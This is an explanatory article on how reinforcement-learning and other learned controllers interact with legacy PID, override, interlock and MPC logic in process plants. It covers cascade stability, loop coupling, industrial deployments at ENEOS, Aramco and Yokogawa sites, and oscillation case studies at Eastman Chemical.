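# Failure modes when learned controllers are layered onto legacy industrial control logic

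## How industrial control is layered

Industrial control systems keep factories, chemical plants and power grids at the temperatures, flows, speeds and voltages they need to run. Most of their logic is fixed. Engineers wrote it, tested it and left it in place, so it responds to a given situation as it did when the plant started up. This legacy control logic consists of fixed loops, sequences, overrides and interlocks. Companies and researchers are now adding learned controllers, whose rule for acting comes from training on data or in simulation. A learned controller usually sends its commands to the old logic instead of replacing it, so its effect on the plant depends on what the old logic does with those commands.

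A distillation column illustrates most of the working parts of industrial control. The column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. More reflux gives a purer top product but requires more steam.

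### The feedback loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator. On the reflux line, these are a flow meter, a small computing device and a valve. The controller compares the measured flow with a target value, the setpoint, and moves the valve to reduce the difference.

Nearly always it does so with some version of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula. Seborg, in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, gives the ideal form, which in slightly simplified symbols reads:

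u(t) = u₀ + K · [ e(t) + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt ]

Here u is the signal to the valve, u₀ is a fixed starting value (the bias), and e is the error (setpoint minus measurement). The engineer chooses the gain K, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td.

Suppose the reflux setpoint is 20 tonnes an hour, the meter reads 18, and K is 1 per cent of valve travel for each tonne an hour of error. The proportional term then opens the valve 2 per cent beyond the bias. This extra opening lasts only as long as some error remains, so with the proportional term alone the flow settles short of the setpoint. In plants of the 1920s, someone had to correct the bias by hand. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) traces the integral term to the "automatic reset" that replaced this manual correction. With Ti at ten seconds, an error that stays at 2 tonnes an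 hour for ten seconds adds another 2 per cent of opening, and the term keeps adding until the error is gone. The derivative term, which process engineers rarely use, acts on the rate of change, so it eases the valve back when the error is already closing fast.

In the early 2000s, Seborg estimated that 85 to 95 per cent of feedback loops in the process industries used PID, or PID without the derivative term. PID is popular largely because it needs no model of the plant. The controller adjusts its output until the measurement matches the setpoint, whatever caused the difference, but nothing in the formula checks whether the measurement is correct.

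### Cascades and the ratio of speeds

Engineers control reflux flow in a distillation column in order to control product purity, so they stack loops in a cascade, in which the output of one controller is the setpoint of the next. In Skogestad's column, a composition controller sends a setpoint to a temperature controller, which sends a setpoint to the flow controller, which moves the valve.

If the pressure ahead of the reflux valve drops, the inner flow loop restores the flow before the temperature has time to shift. The loop also compensates for irregularities in the valve. A valve may pass very little extra flow over the first part of its travel and much more over the next, but with strong feedback the measured flow still follows the setpoint. An engineer can then tune the temperature controller as though it commanded the flow directly.

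All this depends on speed. Call the closed-loop time constant of a loop the time it needs to cover about 63 per cent of a step change in its setpoint, and write τ₁ for the outer loop and τ₂ for the inner one. After four time constants a simple (first-order) inner loop has covered 98 per cent of the step, which for practical purposes means that it has finished before the outer loop makes its next move. Skogestad reaches the same factor of four by another route. If both loops behave as first-order systems, the response of the pair depends on the roots of

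τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

where s is the variable of the Laplace transform, the standard tool for such equations. Complex roots mean oscillation, and the roots are real only if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4. The working rule is a ratio between 4 and 10, with 10 preferable. At about 3 or below the loops start to fight, and performance suffers even when everything else is as designed. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) likewise requires a clear separation of time scales in all three of the designs it compares.

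The ratio between the response times of the outer and inner loops can change after commissioning. If the inner process comes to respond more weakly to its valve, the inner loop slows down, τ₂ grows and the margin shrinks, even though nobody has changed the tuning. A larger ratio protects against this but makes the outer loops slower. With a factor of 10 at each step, a 10-second flow loop implies a 100-second temperature loop and a composition loop of about 17 minutes. If a downstream unit sets the composition target, this adds another outer loop, which takes nearly three hours.

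### Logic that takes command away

So far every command has reached the valve. Much legacy logic exists to make sure that, under stated conditions, it does not.

An override transfers control of a valve or a setpoint from one controller to another when a limit is near. Suppose the controller for the temperature at the bottom of the column outputs a steam valve opening of 70 per cent, while the controller for the pressure limit outputs 55. A low selector sends the smaller value to the valve, and the pressure stays within bounds. The temperature controller still computes an output, but it no longer reaches the valve, so nothing controls the temperature while the override lasts. Where one limit requires more steam and another requires less, engineers put selectors in series, with the most important limit last. The valve itself cannot move past fully open or fully shut, and Skogestad treats this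 as a hidden selector at the end of every chain.

Skogestad also dislikes the word "override" because it suggests an improvised fix, when the switch usually gives the best result available, at least in steady operation. A plant's most profitable operating point is often at one of its limits, so a column may run normally for long periods with a controller switched out by an override.

An interlock forces or blocks an action when a set condition holds. It might close the steam valve whenever the reflux pump stops, or keep the pump from starting until there is liquid for it to draw on. A sequence takes the plant through ordered steps, with a test that must be met before each move to the next. A start-up sequence, for example, sends cooling water to the condenser, then turns on the steam, then runs the plant at full reflux with no product leaving, and only then starts drawing product. In batch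 plants, which make many pharmaceuticals and specialty chemicals, the whole production run follows a recipe of such steps.

The ordinary control system also checks measurements against limits. A small violation puts a message on the operator's screen, and a serious one shuts equipment down. For the worst hazards, the plant has a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and final valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set threshold. On the column, this might be a separate pressure sensor wired to a separate steam shut-off valve. The separation is meant to keep the protection working if the ordinary controls fail. According to NIST, engineers historically kept such systems physically and logically apart from everything else. Some newer products combine control and safety functions and let the two exchange data, though the safety part must still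 meet IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries.

### Predictive control, optimisation and the operator

Single loops have a weakness that a column exposes quickly. Raising the reflux purifies the top product but also changes what arrives at the bottom, where another loop responds with more steam, which changes the top again. Model predictive control (MPC) handles such interactions together. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, define it as a class of algorithms that use an explicit process model to compute an optimal profile of future moves. At each step the controller takes the latest measurements, predicts where the plant is heading, and looks for the moves that minimise a sum such as

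J = Σ [ (y − yₛ)ᵀ Q (y − yₛ) + Δuᵀ R Δu ]

over the coming steps. The first part penalises distance between the outputs y and their setpoints yₛ, the second penalises large moves Δu, and the engineer sets the weights Q and R. The controller makes the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation. Limits on pressure or valve travel enter the calculation as explicit constraints. In the usual arrangement the moves are new setpoints for PID loops, although MPC can also drive a valve directly.

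MPC uses a process model that is generally fitted to data from plant tests, in which engineers disturb the inputs and record the response around the clock for days or even weeks. The controller then chooses its actions by solving an optimisation problem whose aims and limits an engineer wrote down. In a learned controller, by contrast, training produces the rule for choosing actions. MPC became common in refineries and petrochemical plants by the end of the 1980s but spread much more slowly elsewhere. Skogestad still regards PID loops with selectors and similar elements as the main tool in most other process industries.

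An optimisation layer may sit higher still, choosing setpoints to minimise the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products. Most plants have no such layer, although textbook diagrams routinely show one. Instead, people choose the setpoints, or selectors hold the plant at a profitable limit.

Human operators work alongside all of these layers. They use the control room screens to change setpoints and respond to alarms, and they can switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves. Some of the slowest loops in a plant depend entirely on people. Many quality measurements come from a laboratory that analyses samples one to three times a day, and someone has to read the result and decide what to change.

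| Layer | Its work on the column | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Motor drives and other fast electronics | Hold the speed of the reflux pump | Milliseconds |
| Flow loop | Moves the reflux valve | Runs every second or faster; settles in about 10 seconds |
| Temperature loop | Sets the reflux flow setpoint | Minutes |
| Composition loop or MPC | Sets the temperature setpoint | Recalculates about once a minute; settles in tens of minutes |
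| Coordination and optimisation | Choose purity and throughput | One to four hours |
| Planning and scheduling | Choose feedstock and product grade | Days |
| Operator | Changes setpoints, answers alarms, takes over valves | Minutes to hours |
| Safety instrumented system | Shuts off the steam | Stands by; acts when a threshold is passed |

The two lowest control rows belong to the regulatory layer, which moves equipment to hold setpoints. The supervisory layer chooses those setpoints. The temperature loop belongs partly to each layer, and in practice the boundary between them is often this unclear.

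### What runs where, and why it stays

The logic runs on several kinds of machine. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer close to the equipment. Seborg describes its typical work as logic and sequencing, but it can also run PID loops. A distributed control system (DCS) is a network of controllers and operators' screens covering one site; on the column it would hold the PID loops and the selectors. MPC often runs on a separate supervisory computer that writes setpoints into the DCS. Power grids and pipelines cover too large an area for this arrangement, so they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote stations, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints when needed. Local devices such as protective relays can act without waiting for the centre.

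*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, arranges the same equipment by the levels of the Purdue Model, a widely used map of industrial networks. Sensors and valves are at level 0; PLCs are at level 1; DCS, SCADA and operator screens are at level 2; site-wide systems such as data archives are at level 3; and business computing is above that.

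NIST gives the usual lifetime of equipment at the lower levels as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computing. A large continuous plant stops for maintenance only once or twice a year, and its owner has to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Vendor and user must both test a software change thoroughly, and some systems need formal revalidation afterwards. Owners therefore extend and update existing systems far more often than they design new ones. The logic can outlive the hardware, because a plant replacing its controllers has little reason to question an interlock that has worked for twenty years and will tend to copy it to the new ones.

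Plants may lose knowledge of their control logic while the logic is still in use. Skogestad quotes Myke King, who had worked in oil and petrochemicals. King wrote in 2011 that the expertise to apply the older techniques had become rare. Anyone connecting a new controller to a forty-year-old set of selectors may find nobody on site who can explain all of them.

### The layering assumption

Engineers design each control layer above the valve as if the layer below it were already at its setpoint. For example, a temperature controller sends a flow setpoint, and engineers tune it as if the flow already matched that value. This simplification is safe if the lower layer responds faster than the one above it, follows its setpoint and reports its state accurately.

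Skogestad answers the standing objection that the layers of a control system use inconsistent models. An optimiser may have a detailed nonlinear model of the column, MPC a linear one fitted to test data, and a PID loop almost none. Skogestad argues that this does no harm, because the lower layers follow the setpoints from above and any discrepancy disappears once the transient has passed. The argument requires a loop with integral action, a sound sensor and a valve with travel left. If a selector has handed the valve to another controller, or the valve is already fully open, the flow stays away from its setpoint, and the layer above keeps adjusting that setpoint without affecting the flow.

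A valve limit or a selector can prevent a controller's computed output from reaching the process. Good conventional design provides for this with a return signal. In the PID arrangement that Skogestad recommends, the controller receives both the value it computed and the value that reached the process. But engineers connect these signals loop by loop, for the controllers they know about. A controller added twenty years later receives them only if someone finds them and connects them. The following sections describe mechanisms by which the layering assumption fails.

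Many of the learned controllers that researchers propose for plants come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the resulting costs and adjusts its behaviour to lower the total. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that takes the plant's present state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as finding the policy π that minimises the expected sum of costs, E[Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁)], where x is the state, u the action and φ the cost of one step. For the column, x might be its temperatures and flows, u a new reflux setpoint, and φ the cost of steam and impure product. The policy covers every state the plant may reach, whereas a plan would give only one good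 series of moves. MPC uses its model to search for the next move at each step. With a trained policy, most of that search happens during training, and the controller only has to evaluate a function in operation. The policy may then stay fixed or keep changing while it runs, in which case it is also an adaptive controller.

A policy can enter the hierarchy at almost any level. Bloor and colleagues describe policies that retune PID loops, policies with the PID structure built in, and policies that choose setpoints for an MPC layer below them. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) adds the option of replacing the MPC or the optimiser. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of industrial control, and these are tightest near the valve, so timing favours the upper levels. But a policy placed higher has more legacy logic between it and the equipment.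 If its training simulator delivered every flow at the setpoint, the policy was not trained for cases where a selector gives control of the valve to another controller.

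## Learned controllers in working plants

A learned controller can work with legacy control logic in four ways. It can write setpoints, tune the gains of a PID loop, add a correction to an existing controller's output, or move the valve or motor directly. The choice determines how much of the legacy logic still acts on the learned controller's commands.

| Place of attachment | What goes in | What comes out | Legacy logic that remains beneath |
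|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | Plant measurements, sometimes prices or demand | Setpoints for PID loops or for MPC | The whole regulatory layer, overrides, interlocks |
| PID gains | Setpoint, measurement and recent performance of the loop | New values of K, Ti and Td | The PID calculation itself, overrides, interlocks |
| Correction | Measurements and the legacy controller's recent outputs | An amount to add to the legacy output | The legacy controller, which computes the rest of the command; overrides, interlocks |
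| Actuator | Measurements and targets | A valve position or motor speed | Limits on the output, interlocks, the safety instrumented system |

### Setpoints and gains

The survey by Bloor and colleagues indicates that letting a learned controller write the setpoints might help when electricity prices move about as fast as the plant does. In that case, a setpoint chosen now limits what the plant can do in the next expensive hour, so the controller has to weigh the whole sequence. If the plant settles long before prices or demand change, each setpoint is a separate optimisation that simpler methods can handle. In one design from the survey, a policy sets the economic schedule and an MPC layer beneath it enforces the constraints. A language model can fill the same role as the policy, and researchers have tested one as supervisor of a simulated distillation column.

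When a learned controller only tunes the gains, the PID loop still controls the valve. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade overview, presents this as one of the most practical industrial uses of reinforcement learning, because it suits old systems and preserves their safety certifications. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) builds the PID formula into the policy. A neural network takes the state of the process as input and outputs gains, which the formula uses to compute an action. On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, this policy followed setpoints better than a fixed-gain PID controller. It also did better than an ordinary learned policy, especially on setpoint changes outside the training range.

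In this policy, as in the ideal PID formula, K multiplies both the present error and the accumulated error. Suppose the reflux flow is at its setpoint and the integral term alone holds the valve 40 per cent open. A tuner that raises K by a tenth moves the valve at once to 44 per cent, although there was no error. A controller that stores the integral term after multiplying it by the gain avoids this jump, so anyone adding a learned tuner to an old loop has to find out which version the loop uses.

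### Corrections and direct control

In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) keep the conventional controller running and add a learned correction to its output. The combined command is C = a_E + a_A, where a_E comes from the conventional controller and a_A from the learned one. They tested the scheme on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark plant with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. The learned controller started by imitating the conventional one, which avoided a long period of random trials. A statistical model detected abnormal plant states from the measurements and switched on the correction only in those states.

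An integral term in the legacy loop can cancel a correction of this kind. If the learned controller adds 3 per cent to the opening of the reflux valve, the flow rises above its setpoint, and integral action removes the 3 per cent. A brief correction can still help the plant through a disturbance, but a lasting one also requires somebody to change the setpoint. Abbas and colleagues give the learned controller a short history of the legacy controller's outputs, so it at least has the information to anticipate this reaction.

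*Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (2022), a conference abstract on a simulated reactor, describes a sum with shifting weights. In its simplest form this would be

u = (1 − w)·u_legacy + w·u_learned

The weight w grows as the learned controller's expected performance improves, and the conventional controller gradually drops out. But the learned controller estimates that performance itself. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) notes that one common learning algorithm often overestimates the value of extreme actions, a well-known fault. An estimate with that fault could raise w before the learned controller performs well enough to justify the increase.

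Once w reaches 1, only the learned controller moves the actuator, and no faster loop beneath it corrects for a sticky valve or a change in supply pressure. Electronic Design describes such direct control as rarely acceptable in safety-critical plants, but the best-documented installation uses it.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, the main raw material, using waste heat and steam. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the control-system maker Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators used to adjust two valves on this column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate the task with PID loops and with advanced process control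 (MPC and similar methods). Its engineers chose the column for reinforcement learning because of those failures, since they did not want to replace conventional control where it worked.

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa supplied FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. Engineers then checked the policy's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour or doubted the energy saving, they retrained it.

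For the next six months, the learned controller only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. They had time to do this because the column needed an adjustment only every quarter of an hour, but the same process would be too slow for a flow loop that settles in ten seconds. Since the plant received only settings that an operator had approved, this period gave no evidence of how it would respond to the others.

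Direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 35 days (840 hours). The policy set both valves, and Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and the plant made no off-specification product. Rule-based limits constrained the policy's output, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to ordinary DCS control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

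The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and the company formally adopted it in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Staff say it operates within 5 per cent either side of the target level, and they hope to narrow the band to about 2 per cent.

The main result is a 40 per cent cut in steam compared with the amount previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control (Yokogawa 2023, footnote). Some of the saving may therefore come simply from automating the valves, because a machine can adjust both together and continuously, while an operator made a change every 15 minutes. A newly designed MPC on the same column would have been a more demanding comparison, but the companies report no such trial.

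Yokogawa also counts it as a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. Its later account says that a new version, with higher stability, began operation in April 2022, right after that shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old version would have worked in the modified plant. But the following year of operation used the revised version, so it provides little evidence of how well an unrevised one would work after changes to the plant.

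### Refinery, gas plant and power station

ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, runs a separate system at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Tokyo firm Preferred Networks. It also started on a butadiene unit. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced two consecutive days of autonomous operation, and continuous operation began in January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023). A year later the companies extended the work to a much larger job, running the atmospheric distillation unit that makes the first separation of crude oil. According to ENEOS (2024), the system there monitors 930 sensors, controls 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once. It has to keep the unit steady when the refinery switches crudes, which changes the feed to the whole column.

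ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation, with better economy, stability and efficiency than under manual control. The 2024 announcement gives no percentages for these gains. It also does not name the learning method or specify whether the system positions the 13 valves itself or sends setpoints to loops that do, so the installation cannot be confidently assigned to one of the four places.

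At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa has installed several coordinated FKDPP controllers on the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solvent to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas and then regenerates the solvent with steam. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's CENTUM control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. They introduced the controllers in three phases, section by section, until the core of the process was under autonomous control. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and around 5 per cent in power use, with far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it published these figures in October 2025. Yokogawa did not state in the announcement how many valves or setpoints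 the controllers command.

The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority says an AI-powered gas turbine controller developed with Siemens Energy raised its power output by 28.9 MW (TradeArabia, *AI-powered gas turbine controller boosts Dewa power output by 28.9 MW*, 2026).

Yokogawa has since put learned control into its standard product. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the first day of sale for a CENTUM release with built-in AI functions. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the learned controller runs as a block inside the field control station, which also executes the PID loops, and that operators monitor it on their usual screens. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, which appear without prior human review, so this detail needs confirmation. If it is right, a plant can now add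 a learned controller much as it would add another PID block, without a separate computer.

All the performance figures from these sites come from companies that sell the controller, helped to develop it or run the plant. Yokogawa and ENEOS cite two outside firms, IoT Analytics and Globe-ing, but these support only the claims to be first in the world, not the savings. Companies also have little reason to announce failed trials. The installations are good evidence that learned controllers can run for years on real equipment, but much weaker evidence of how often they go wrong.

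### Frozen or still learning

The Yokkaichi record indicates that the controller there stays fixed between releases, whereas Electronic Design describes reinforcement learning controllers as continuously updating their policies. Yokogawa trained the Yokkaichi policy on a simulator and replaced it with a new version in April 2022. The plant's staff have since been preparing another version and say that they can return to the current one if the new one is unsatisfactory. Le Fil IA likewise describes the new CENTUM block as computing its commands from a model that FKDPP has already produced. At Fadhili, too, the controller was trained on a simulator before it was connected to the plant, and Yokogawa mentions no further learning in service. It is unclear from the Kawasaki and Dubai announcements whether the controllers there continue to learn in service.

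Controllers that keep learning while they run are easier to find in simulation than in working plants. The 2022 conference abstract includes a "re-learning" stage, in which slow changes in the simulated reactor trigger updates to the running policy. The PID tuner of Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues is a less obvious case. The loop adapts because its gains change with the operating point, but the network that sets them can stay fixed after training. An engineer could in principle tabulate the network's outputs in advance, as with an ordinary gain schedule.

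### What is new compared with MPC

MPC has sat on top of PID loops for decades. Overrides can discard its setpoints too, and its model can go out of date, so learned controllers arguably inherit these problems. The two kinds of controller also overlap. Bloor and colleagues note in the 2024 study that engineers already use neural networks to model difficult processes inside MPC. Such a controller has a learned model but still chooses its next move by optimisation.

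The clearest difference between MPC and a policy trained by reinforcement learning is that MPC keeps using an explicit process model after the design work is done. An engineer can look up how much an extra tonne of reflux should change the product purity, and correct that number if a plant test contradicts it. MPC also predicts the next measurements at every step, so a growing gap between prediction and measurement is an early sign that the model is out of date. The Yokkaichi policy also depended on a model, its simulator, whose errors could pass into the policy. But a policy that only returns valve positions makes no prediction to check. Engineers can get the same warning by running the simulator alongside the policy, provided that somebody keeps the simulator up to date.

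MPC treats limits as explicit constraints, whereas constrained reinforcement learning typically satisfies them in expectation, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a policy that holds a vessel at 8 bar half the time and at 11 bar the other half averages 9.5 bar, so it satisfies a 10 bar limit in expectation while exceeding it half the time.

The gain margin of a loop is the factor by which the process response can strengthen before the loop goes unstable. Engineers can calculate it for a PID loop from a linear model of the process. They can do the same for MPC with a linear model and a quadratic cost, as long as no limit is active, because the optimisation then reduces to a fixed linear feedback rule. Active limits make the analysis harder, so MPC's advantage here is only partial. According to the survey, standard formulations of reinforcement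 learning guarantee neither stability nor offset-free tracking, which is the ability to return exactly to the setpoint under a lasting disturbance. PID's integral term provides offset-free tracking, but a designer has to build something equivalent into a learned policy. Engineers can linearise a neural network around an operating point and compute a margin there, but that margin may not hold at other operating points.

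How smoothly a controller moves depends on what its designer penalised. In MPC, the weight R sets this penalty explicitly, whereas a learned policy moves smoothly only if its training rewarded smoothness. Gu and colleagues, who work for the industrial AI company Liveline Technologies, warn that a reward based on setpoint error alone encourages a policy to swing between extremes. Their own reward also accounts for energy use and mechanical wear, but it doesn't directly penalise the size of each move. In the Industrial Benchmark simulation, one of their three learning algorithms still produced a policy that switched the controls abruptly between extremes and never settled.

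In the same experiment, Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm 50 times from scratch with the same task, reward and settings, so the runs differed only in their random starting values and random trials. With two of the algorithms, some policies solved the task and others failed badly. One failed policy drove the output to 100 when the setpoint was 70. With MPC, an engineer who changes one weight or model coefficient can usually foresee the direction of the effect, and solving the same problem twice gives the same answer. A retrained policy, however, may behave differently from its predecessor in states where nobody intended a change. The plant has to test it as a new controller, so the ability to restore the old version, as at Yokkaichi, is important.

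Gu and colleagues conclude that learning works best as a tool for discovery. Their best policy had found good values for two secondary settings of the simulated process. They fixed those values permanently, retuned an ordinary PID controller for the third variable, and reached a total reward of −203.46, against −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for PID with the two settings at neutral. This leaves no learned controller in service and nothing to retrain. But the two values, −1 and +1, lie at the ends of the permitted range. The researchers searched 100 combinations of PID gains for each version of the controller, and a similar sweep over the two settings might have found the same values without reinforcement learning.

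## Oscillation between control loops

Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together, even if neither is faulty. When both run, each acts on a process that includes the other, and the pair may correct too strongly or too late. The plant and grid incidents described below involved conventional controllers, and the learned controllers appear only in simulations.

### Two controllers on one process

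Take a process that reproduces its input exactly, but ten minutes late. If the valve signal u rises by 1, the measurement rises by 1 ten minutes afterwards. An integral controller moves the signal at a rate proportional to the error e:

du/dt = k · e

where k is the gain per minute. Suppose the measurement is already swinging up and down every 40 minutes. Integral action lags the error by a quarter of a cycle, because the signal keeps rising for as long as the error stays positive. The ten-minute delay adds another quarter. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, when it reinforces the swing.

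Whether the swing then grows depends on the size of the correction. For a swing of angular frequency ω, integral action returns k/ω of the original size. At a 40-minute period ω is 2π/40, or about 0.157 per minute, so the swing dies away if k is smaller than that. For any delay θ the condition is

k · θ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

and at the limit the loop swings with a period of four times the delay.

If a legacy loop with a gain of 0.08 and a new controller with a gain of 0.10 read the same measurement and add their outputs, both integrate the same error, so their combined gain is 0.18.

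| In service | Gain per minute | Gain × delay | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy loop alone | 0.08 | 0.8 | Stable; gain could rise 1.96 times |
| New controller alone | 0.10 | 1.0 | Stable; gain could rise 1.57 times |
| Both | 0.18 | 1.8 | Unstable |

The exact solution for the pair gives an oscillation with a period of 38.5 minutes and an amplitude that grows by about 45 per cent each cycle. Testing the new controller with the legacy loop in manual would not have revealed this oscillation.

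The total gain depends on how the two outputs are combined. The shifting weights described earlier sum to 1, so in this example they would keep the total gain between 0.08 and 0.10, and the loop would remain stable. A learned correction added to a running loop contributes its full gain. To keep a gain margin of two, the total gain must stay below 0.079, and the legacy loop already uses all of that, leaving no room for a correction with its own integral action.

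### A slower loop underneath

Controllers in a cascade interact through their speeds. Let an outer integral controller with a gain of 0.1 per minute send setpoints to an inner loop that follows them with time constant T. The behaviour of the pair depends on the roots of

T·s² + s + 0.1 = 0

which is Skogestad's cascade equation with an outer time constant of ten minutes. The damping ratio is

ζ = 1 / (2·√(0.1·T))

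A value of 1 or more means the response to a setpoint change does not overshoot. Below 1, the response overshoots and rings, and the ringing lasts longer as the value falls.

The damping ratio is 1.12 when the inner loop has a time constant of 2 minutes. If the inner loop slows to 20 minutes, the ratio drops to 0.35. A step in the target then makes the measurement overshoot by about 30 per cent and oscillate with a period of about 95 minutes before it settles. The damping ratio is 1 when the inner time constant is 2.5 minutes, which makes the inner loop four times as fast as the outer one.

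An inner loop can slow down while the outer controller stays the same, for example because a technician detuned the loop to spare a worn valve or because a heat exchanger fouled. A learned policy trained on a simulator whose inner loop responds in two minutes would keep applying the rule it learned there. Comparing the installed policy with the tested version would reveal no difference, so somebody has to measure the inner loop's response time to detect the change.

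In theory, this pair stays stable however slow the inner loop gets, but real processes also have delays. The pair becomes unstable at about 14 minutes of extra delay with the two-minute inner loop, and at about 11 minutes with the 20-minute loop.

### Coupling through the process

Controllers that move different valves can still affect each other, as the reflux and steam loops do on the distillation column. The relative gain array is the standard measure of such coupling. For an input u₁ and an output y₁, its entry is a ratio:

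λ = (effect of u₁ on y₁ with the other loops switched off) / (effect of u₁ on y₁ with the other loops holding their own variables constant)

With two inputs and two outputs, and with gᵢⱼ as the steady-state effect of input j on output i, this becomes

λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂))

Each row and column of the array sums to 1, so a single number determines the array for a two-by-two process. A value of 1 means that closing the second loop does not change the effect of the first valve. At 0.5, closing the second loop doubles that effect. If the second loop is fast, the product of gain and delay for the legacy loop in the first example then rises from 0.8 to 1.6, which is just past the stability limit. A negative value means that closing the second loop reverses the effect of the first valve, so the first controller moves it in the wrong direction.

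Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, gives a relative gain of about 36 for a simulated column that uses reflux and vapour flow to control the two purities. When the bottom loop is working, it cancels about 97 per cent of the lasting effect that extra reflux would otherwise have on the top product. An engineer who tunes the top loop under those conditions will choose a high gain. If the bottom loop later goes into manual, or an override takes its valve, the top product can become up to 36 times as responsive to reflux. The change would be smaller for a fast top loop, because 36 is a steady-state figure and the coupling takes time to develop.

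Engineers use the array mainly to decide which valve should control which measurement. Bloor and colleagues used it to pair the coolant temperature with the product concentration and the inlet flow with the volume in their simulated reactor, before training the network that sets the PID gains. A learned policy that moves both inputs together can in principle account for the coupling between them. But it learns the coupling as it was in the training plant, with whichever other loops were in automatic at the time.

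### A 68-minute cycle at Eastman Chemical

*Advances and New Directions in Plant-Wide Controller Performance Assessment* (Thornhill and Horch, 2006) explains why coupling has become stronger in modern plants. Process control moves variation away from the product and into places that can absorb it, such as buffer tanks and the steam supply. Newer plants hold less material in tanks, recycle more of it and reuse heat between units, so a variation may travel on to the next unit.

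At Eastman Chemical's works in Kingsport, Tennessee, most measurements in a section with two distillation columns cycled every 68 minutes, and process experts had several competing theories about the cause. Horch, Cox and Bonavita (2007) report in *Peak performance* that software that compared the waveforms pointed to one level controller, LC2, as the likely cause. To test this, engineers retuned LC2 to act four to five times as aggressively. LC2 then cycled much faster, and the 68-minute cycle disappeared from the other measurements.

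The most likely cause of the oscillation was a sticking valve in the LC2 loop. A sticking valve stays still while the controller's integral term builds up, then jumps too far, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The flow through LC2's valve disturbed the level regulated by a second controller, LC1. LC1 worked as intended and corrected the level by changing the feed to the second column, but this passed the oscillation on to several other variables there, including the flow of top product.

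In another part of the works, a sticking valve in one vaporiser's level loop made the pressure in a steam-heated vaporiser system oscillate every 220 seconds. Staff had suspected a different vaporiser, the one that controlled the pressure. The article appeared in the magazine of ABB, which sells the software, but an Eastman employee co-wrote it and the engineers confirmed both findings by experiment.

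Software can find a sticking valve because the valve produces a jerky waveform, which becomes smoother as it spreads through tanks and columns. The most irregular signal therefore tends to be closest to the source. Two healthy controllers that interact produce no such irregularity to trace. Thornhill and Horch describe a refinery separation unit that had both kinds of oscillation at once. One had a period of about seven minutes and came from a faulty steam flow meter in an inner loop, where condensate collected and periodically drained through the meter. The other had a period of just over six minutes and appeared in two pressure controllers, with no irregularity in its waveform. They suspected that the controllers were interacting, because setpoint changes in one started swings in both.

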